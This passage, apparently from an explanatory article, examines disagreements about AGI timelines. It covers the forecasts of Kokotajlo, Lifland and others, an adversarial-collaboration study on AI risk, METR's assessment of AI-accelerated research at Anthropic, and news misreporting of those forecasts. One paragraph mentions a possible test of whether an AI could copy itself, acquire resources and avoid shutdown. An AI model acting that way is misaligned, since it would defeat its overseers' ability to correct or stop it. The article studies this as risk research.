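The three have since moved by very different amounts. In early 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. He later pushed his dates back, but by November 2026 he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* introduces Cotra, who now works at METR, as thinking that "self-sufficient AI" is nearly imminent, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee as believing it may never come. Such an AI could maintain itself and keep growing in numbers if every human died, so it would need physical abilities that remote work does not. Cotra's view suggests that she has moved a long way, but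 it is not an update of her 13-year forecast.

Erdil, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, had cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30 by early 2025. AI companies' revenue particularly impressed him, but he did not cut the median further because AI's progress in keeping track of long tasks and acting independently had been about as fast as he expected. In his later comments on the scenario, he still put the chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years below 30%.

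### The same benchmark scores, different dates

People with later dates may expect benchmark scores to rise more slowly. Epoch AI found some support for this in a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later.

But a forecaster can also expect scores to rise rapidly and think they are weak evidence of when AI will do real work. According to Epoch AI, this was a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 when the two views were compared, and Erdil, who argued that AGI was several decades away. Much of their disagreement was about how well benchmarks represent progress towards AI that can replace human workers, and much less of it was about how fast the scores would rise.

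RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems from METR, measures skills that AI researchers use, and a score of 1 corresponds to a human expert baseline. But its tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom require several jobs at once, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code. So two people could both predict a score of 1.1, yet one could expect automated research soon afterwards while the other expected years of further difficulty. Reaching that score would not resolve their disagreement about dates.

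A better question for such a pair would be closer to the work itself, such as whether an AI can maintain a large program for a month without help. They could also use revenue, because customers pay for usefulness as well as test results. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold during 2025, to $30.4 billion. Erdil had already treated revenue as a reason to shorten his forecast. Lifland and Erdil would still have to say in advance how much growth would change their dates, since a business can grow quickly while still being far from replacing all remote workers.

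### An organised search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most systematic attempt to find cruxes about AI. The study was about the risk of catastrophe, but its method can also be used for the dates of milestones. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI.

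This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before suggesting cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions meant to take about ten minutes each, and developed four for closer study.

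The groups hardly converged. Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the five-point fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the stronger reaction to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

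Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Near-term predictions didn't explain much of the gap either. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations of danger, and a no would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of opponents on this measure, the question would close about 5% of the gap in expectation, reducing it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Anna and Ben's invented question would close more than a third of their gap, if the chance of a yes were midway between their estimates.

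Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how informative a question was for one person, compared with an oracle who revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and gives the question a 20% chance of resolving yes. The estimate would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. Even a question that changes one person's estimate this substantially may not bring two people closer to agreement. The concerned group learned most from questions about AI alignment, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI.

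The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The arithmetic of Anna and Ben's crux gives a more exact reason: when opponents expect the same results, those results can't be expected to bring them closer. In the institute's 2022 tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

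Several questions together might do better, but the institute didn't know how strongly their answers were correlated. If an AI that can avoid being shut down is also likely to be able to write and deploy other AIs, learning that it can do the second adds less once forecasters know it can do the first. The institute also ranked questions by their expected effect, so a very unlikely event could rank low even if it would change minds dramatically. Forecasters should still write such events down, because they will need to react quickly if one occurs.

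In the study's questions about timing, the two groups agreed that AI would probably become highly capable this century, but disagreed about when it would transform the world. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when they estimated the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

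One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to important new information. That explanation is reasonable, but the question is a poor crux for comparing forecasts because it doesn't identify the information. Researchers should follow up by asking what evidence would have changed those colleagues' minds.

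Small changes in opinion are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), which draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that they usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. The sample included only people who had completed a collaboration, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

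## How one team's medians parted and converged, April 2025 to November 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have dated their forecasts for years, so their record shows how each responds to new evidence. People who share a model should revise their forecasts in the same direction when they learn the same thing. If one revises much further than the other, they may differ on something their median dates did not reveal.

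| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic. Lifland: early dates from the *AI 2027* model |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: broad agreement with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI slowed some programmers down |
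| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: interim results from the new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 | First forecast for this milestone |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC, at full speed | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue as new methods |
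| August 2026 | SAR, at full speed | end of 2028 | about 2030 | As for AC |
| November 2026 | SAR, no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. Lifland's January forecast of 2035 is for AGI, which the AI Futures Project records as TED-AI, while his April forecast of mid-2030 is for the Automated Coder, so the gap between them doesn't show that his timeline shortened.

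### How the gap closed before *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's AGI medians were three years apart, the smallest gap up to then. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060 and Kokotajlo's was 2029. Nearly all the change after that was in Lifland's median, which moved to 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2032 by the end of that year.

Some of his reasons were about AI. In 2022, for example, progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks had been much faster than he predicted. Other reasons were social. In 2021 he generally assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety lean towards early dates, so he discounted their views. He thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates, though he has forgotten the details.

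Kokotajlo moved the other way in February 2025, from 2027 to 2028. He credited Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" argument, which starts from an estimate of when AI will master a benchmark and adds time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. He suspected that he found the argument persuasive only because recent events, such as slower gains from pretraining, had already changed his intuitions. By April 2025 both men had moved their medians closer together, partly because of each other's influence or that of mutual acquaintances. The three-year gap was probably smaller than if they had worked independently.

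### Moving together in both directions

Over the next nine months, both men moved their AGI medians later. If a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so the gap grew from three years to four. But Kokotajlo's change was slightly larger in proportion to the time between his forecast and his median date. That time grew from 3.2 years to 4.9 for Kokotajlo (about 53%) and from 6.2 to 8.9 for Lifland (about 44%). The wider gap in years does not show that the two had begun to interpret the evidence differently.

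In April 2026 both men's medians moved earlier, and the AI Futures Project reminded readers in the subtitle of its update that it had promised to move in both directions. A forecaster who can predict the direction of his next change should make it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that he is absorbing evidence too slowly. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later four times in a row between January 2025 and January 2026. The passage of time explains part of that run, because each month without AGI rules out some early dates and moves the median slightly later. From April 2026 onwards both men's medians moved earlier repeatedly, which the passage of time can't explain.

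In August Lifland and colleagues said that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then 15 months away and Lifland's was 41 months away, compared with about 27 and 51 months in April. The gap between the two medians had hardly changed, but Lifland's was now nearly three times as far away as Kokotajlo's, up from less than twice as far. Some of this increase would have happened even if neither had changed his mind, because the ratio between the times left until two fixed dates rises as the dates approach.

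### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR's researchers studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes them as saying they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

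The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x.

Progress can speed up without AI, because a company can also hire more people or buy more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It offered what it called a "guess" that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Its firmer claim was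 that AI probably accounted for a majority.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Even if they were accurate, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because staff would still have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

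Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the 1.9x estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Unreleased models also matter a great deal. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

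### What the AI Futures Project changed

Five days later Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, which they rushed out because they thought the matter urgent. All six authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. On the same assumption, their chances of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the largest of many influences.

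They began by separating AI's contribution from the rest of the acceleration. Their estimate was that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. METR's figures give the same answer:

AI-driven acceleration = 1 + AI's share × (overall acceleration − 1)

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The table shows how much the same formula's answer depends on its inputs. It uses the overall accelerations METR got from different methods and sets AI's share at either 50%, the least that "a majority" could mean, or 80%.

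| Overall acceleration | AI-driven, at a 50% share | AI-driven, at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest estimate) | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 1.4x (with other companies' models) | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2.9x (highest estimate) | 1.95x | 2.52x |

An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x would put the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, according to thezvi. The row that includes other companies' models would therefore have surprised him very little, but the main estimate is well above his range.

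A forecaster who gave something a 4% chance and then reads that it has happened should also doubt the report. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of producing an estimate like this one if the true acceleration was at least 1.7x, and a 5% chance if it was lower. Both percentages are invented. The chance that the acceleration really was that large would then be

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 33%

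Someone who fully believed the August model would still have thought METR's estimate was probably too high. The AI Futures Project instead concluded that its model had been wrong and began listing possible reasons, without settling on one. That is defensible, since its members had never treated the model's output as their whole opinion, but it means the November forecasts rest on a judgement to trust METR's estimate over the model as well as on new data.

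### Six routes to 2027

The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulated runs with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point gained on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
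| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The February date comes from keeping only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of the runs from Kokotajlo's inputs had reached an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x by November, so the runs that remain were extreme cases in the model. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later, because runs that meet both conditions have been speeding up less abruptly.

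Several of the other methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their dates too late. The straight-line forecast for research taste, for example, reaches SAR in 2027 even though it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Self-reported uplift could make dates too early, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model applies only if AI can cause explosive progress by improving software, without more chips.

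The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified version shows how the wait could be so short. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress doubled over the year to October 2026, and will double again each time the company makes as much progress as it did in that year. At twice the pace, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it three, and so on. All the remaining doublings together take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months.

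The result depends on each doubling requiring the same amount of progress. If each required twice as much as the last, every doubling would take a full year, and the pace would grow quickly but never explode. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months that would stop further progress, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

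### How far each forecaster moved

Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo's moved from the end of 2028 to 2027. Both apparently moved in response to the same report, Lifland's by about three years and Kokotajlo's by between one and two. The difference looks like one that could reveal a hidden disagreement.

If each man's forecast for SAR had the same spread as his forecast for the Automated Coder, then in August Kokotajlo gave SAR about a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Lifland, whose median was mid-2030, gave it about 17%. Evidence five times as likely if SAR arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't would raise these to about 64% and 51%. Both could then say that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but they would still be 13 percentage points apart, even though they had given the evidence the same weight. Lifland's median would move further because his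 probability curve was flatter.

The spread on TED-AI shows more directly that the authors still disagreed. An author who gives 65% to TED-AI before 2028 has a median in 2027 or earlier, and one who gives 35% has a median in 2028 or later. The total variation distance between those two forecasts is at least 0.3. They disagree mainly about how quickly a company with a SAR could turn it into an AI that does everything else, and METR's report on a single company's research contains little evidence about that.

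thezvi, who put SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. METR's report had barely changed his own view, because he had already expected roughly what METR found. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, and he thought that anyone who now made a major change should have made much of it months before.

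The complaint is partly fair. How much a forecaster changes his forecast depends on what he expected as well as on how strong the evidence is, and someone who expected the news has no reason to change it. But there was a good reason to wait for METR. A company preparing to go public benefits from appearing to be ahead, so an outside investigation deserved more weight than the company's own estimate.

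### The redactions

The outside investigation was only partly public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team also had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Even Cotra, who works at METR, based her calculation on the public version.

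Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

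That argument may justify the secrecy, but it doesn't make the conclusions easier to verify. Mother Jones adds reasons for caution about METR's independence. METR relies on Anthropic for access, and one of the report's authors was offered a job there during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and said it would now require someone in that position to withdraw.

Anthropic, Cotra and METR also disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible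 that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. The three positions are not far apart, and all are compatible with a true acceleration near 2x.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a writer, made the most detailed case against the early dates in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, citing figures OpenAI and Google had published on how often their AI agents completed actual research tasks of different lengths.

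Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

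Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths are times for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even if that explained a full factor of ten, benchmarks would still overstate the length by a factor of three or four. Naam also acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His stronger claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

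OpenAI's figures look less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, gives these estimates for its agents:

| Length of task for a human | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So if the tasks in both months were similarly difficult, the length of task the agents could complete at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. An 80% standard depends more on short tasks, where occasional misunderstandings and tool failures lower the success rate. Which standard matters depends on how the agent is used. A researcher who checks the results can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company could not replace its researchers with one.

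For the same reason, Naam's data don't contradict METR's estimate. METR's sources at Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and had so far contributed much less on its own. A company could double its pace with agents that work reliably on their own for only 16 minutes. SAR, however, requires AI to do the research without people. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing code to run its models for users, and a company would have to close gaps like that before it could do without its researchers.

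Naam also raised two doubts about METR's estimate. The first was that some of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with competitors. The second was that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, as the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one kind of spending. Naam left open how much of the gain came from AI.

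### METR's update of 20 November

Two weeks after the Anthropic report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also warn in the title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They had added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human completion times METR had to estimate. Because they tested only public models, their results could not confirm or refute the acceleration that METR had found with Anthropic's internal models.

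Progress on coding continued along an exponential trend, but AI did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the weakness on open-ended work and said researchers needed to study it much more.

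These results matter more for SAR than for the Automated Coder. Designing a useful evaluation is part of an AI researcher's job, and it depends on the research taste that separates the two milestones. In August, early results had suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can train AI intensively on these tasks because a computer can reward every correct answer. It's harder to train AI to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

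Forecasters who expect SAR in 2027 must therefore believe either that taste learned on checkable problems will carry over to open ones, or that a company could replace its researchers without much of the taste the new tasks measure. Neither is absurd, and AI has improved quickly at tasks it recently failed. But AI's rate of improvement on the index METR used for Anthropic is weak evidence for either belief, because that index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers.

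### One source or shared insight

The six authors moved together, and much of that movement came from one report. We can see what this does to their agreement by splitting each forecast in two. Suppose Kokotajlo and Lifland would both give a 75% chance of SAR in 2027 if METR's estimate was roughly right, and would return to their August chances of 26% and 17% if it was badly wrong. If q is the chance that METR was roughly right, then

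Kokotajlo: 75% × q + 26% × (1 − q)

Lifland: 75% × q + 17% × (1 − q)

Kokotajlo's chance passes 50% when q is about 49%, and Lifland's when it is about 57%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a shared opinion about METR's reliability could put both men on the same side of 50%. If the estimate then turned out to be badly wrong, both would move back and the old gap would return.

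The methods in the table are less independent than they seem. METR's estimate determines which runs of the full model are kept, and most of the other methods use recent trends from Anthropic's models, research tasks or staff. An error in Anthropic's index, or a burst of progress at that company alone, could make several dates too early.

The people involved also read one another's drafts. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her calculation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it. Jurkovic, who wrote the April 2025 timelines forecast with Lifland, is among the contributors to METR's update of 20 November. Such collaboration is normal in a small field and probably improves the work, but similar forecasts from these people are much weaker evidence than the same forecasts from strangers would be.

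Still, people who rely on the same source can be right to trust it. METR had data that none of the forecasters could have collected. Its finding contradicted what many of them expected and, by thezvi's account, what METR's own team expected, so the investigators are unlikely to have just found what they were looking for. The forecasters are also unlikely to have accepted the finding just to agree with their friends, because they had to abandon a model they had spent a year building.

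A comparable measurement from another company would be a better test than further agreement within the group, and OpenAI released one on 18 November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement.

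## Reporting a disagreement without distorting it

Most people learn about timeline forecasts from news reports, not from the forecasters' own posts. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back about two and a half years since *AI 2027* came out, from 2028 to December 2030. Readers of several newspapers that month could have concluded that he had put back his prediction by seven years, from 2027 to 2034.

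### How two and a half years became seven

The articles followed the release of the AI Futures Model at the end of December. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives four dates, which come from different people and mean different things.

| Date in the article | Source of the date | Milestone | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | Most likely year |
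| "Around 2030" | Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI | Rough median |
| The 2030s | The model, with Lifland's inputs | Automated coding | Model output |
| 2034 | The model, with Lifland's inputs | Superintelligence | Model output |

The model's website showed results for Lifland's median inputs by default. A note in the top left corner explained this, but the AI Futures Project says that The Independent, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that the results were Kokotajlo's view. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave late 2029 for the Automated Coder, so even the move into "the 2030s" depended on whose inputs the site used.

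The seven-year gap has three parts, if we treat a bare year as the middle of that year. One year comes from starting at Kokotajlo's old most likely year, 2027, instead of his old median, 2028. Two and a half years are the actual change in his median. The other three and a half come from replacing his median for AGI with the date that a model, run with a colleague's inputs, gave for superintelligence, a later milestone. His most likely year moved by only one year, from 2027 to 2028, the peak of his January curve.

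The Independent also reported a delay of about three years, which doesn't fit a move from 2027 to 2034. The three years may have referred to coding alone. The article presented Kokotajlo's "around 2030" remark as his explanation of the December model, but the AI Futures Project dates the remark to November, before the model came out. The Independent correctly described 2027 as the most likely year. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied the authors were confident of that date.

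The group accepted part of the blame, admitting that a fair comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its new most likely year or its old medians very prominently. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the scenario's foreword, saying that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The note was a useful warning, but it gave no median date for a journalist to compare with the new forecast.

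After the articles appeared, the group published its old and new forecasts side by side and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. That removes the original confusion, although visitors may now mistake his results for the whole group's. The group also wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors.

The mistake was still being repeated long after the forecasts had changed. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates are wrong. The Independent had at least described 2027 as a most likely year and 2034 as a model's date for superintelligence, but Voss reported both as Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. By then Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecasts earlier, and his median for the Automated Coder was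 November 2027. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* describes 2027 as "a central estimate", which most readers would probably take to mean a median or an average.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gave a range instead of a single year, reporting that the authors now thought AGI likely to arrive between 2029 and 2032. But a range is hard to interpret without its probability. Kokotajlo's January curve gave a 35% chance that AGI would arrive during the next American presidential term, which covers almost exactly the same four years, so he thought AGI was nearly twice as likely to arrive outside the range as inside it. The ends of the range match his and Lifland's December medians for the Automated Coder, late 2029 and mid-2032. Observer may have combined two people's medians for an easier milestone and reported them as a single range for AGI.

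### Why the authors chose 2027

Some readers thought the authors had invited the confusion by setting their scenario in 2027. One argued that the authors, whose medians were 2028 and 2031, should have chosen 2029 or 2030, and that using the most likely year felt slightly disingenuous. This reader predicted that if 2027 passed without an intelligence explosion, many people would dismiss the authors as always wrong and miss the scenario's point.

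Lifland replied that a most likely year was a fine choice if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 only when the draft was nearly finished. The authors had agreed that the scenario would represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Looking back, he thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

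His defence is weakest on openness, because the group later conceded that its medians had been hard to find. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but its summary of the forecast was that coding agents "will finally be good enough" in 2027 to cause an intelligence explosion. A reader who remembered only the summary would have missed the uncertainty about the date.

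Another reader defended the date by comparing the scenario to a project plan. Someone might list the steps of a project and find that they add up to four months, but expect the project to take six because something usually goes wrong. The four-month plan is easier to discuss and criticise because each step is visible. A detailed scenario has the same advantage, but it tends to leave out delays because each one is unlikely.

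Lifland described a similar problem with surprising events in general. Suppose something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any single month leaves it out, but over two years the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%

A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will leave out surprises, even though some will probably happen. If the missing surprises are delays, the story will run too fast. *AI 2027* tries to avoid telling too normal a story, though Lifland thinks it probably should have included more surprises.

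A third reader pointed out that caution can also favour an early date. If a serious danger might arrive much sooner than people expect, it can be prudent to warn them even if it will probably arrive later. This is a good reason to write a scenario set in 2027, but readers also need to know how likely that date is. The group's November 2026 forecast again puts the intelligence explosion in 2027, but this doesn't settle the argument, because even if the year turns out to be right, many readers will have misunderstood how confident the authors were.

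### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord shares the worry about what will happen if 2027 passes quietly, but in *Broad Timelines* he objects to single-year forecasts in general. He thinks many disputes about timelines come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More cautious people stress that it is more likely to take ten or twenty years, and Ord believes both claims.

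Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI, which Ord divides by American presidential term (28%, 35%, 13%, then 24% for everything later), shows how this can happen. All of these statements follow from it:

- There is more than a one in four chance that TED-AI will arrive during the current term.
- It probably won't arrive during the current term.
- It will probably arrive by January 2033.
- There is almost a one in four chance that it won't have arrived by January 2037.

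A journalist who heard the first statement from one person and the second from another could easily report a dispute between two people with identical forecasts. The journalist would avoid this mistake by asking each for the probability of arrival during the current term.

Ord advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He argues that informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must see almost no chance that some equally capable person understands the matter better. Many informed people also have broad forecasts. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

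Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's curve to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this understates what the curve tells us, but that it is still a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. He adds that uncertainty is no excuse for choosing a convenient date, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't.

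Ord applies the same reasoning to long projects. A book needs about five years to have much effect. His one in five chance of transformative AI within that time leaves the book about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, so he no longer thinks it is too late to write one. (He also notes that work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while fewer people are doing it, which is a separate reason to prefer faster projects.)

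Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines, because if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and the world will look enough like today's that people can plan for it in detail. He also expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI came late, more so than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI came early. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, which supported this focus.

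Ord and Greenblatt differ less about dates than about how to act on them. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already focus on it too much. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that work on making a good future better, rather than preventing disaster, could have more effect if AI comes late.

People who plan for an early date don't necessarily expect one. Take Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term, and suppose that an hour of safety work would do three times as much good if TED-AI arrived during that term as it would otherwise. The share of the hour's expected benefit that comes from an arrival during the term is

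(0.28 × 3) / (0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1) = 54%

The factor of three is invented, but it shows how someone could sensibly spend much of their time preparing for an event they think unlikely. A reporter who inferred that person's forecast from their work would get it wrong.

### Comparing formats

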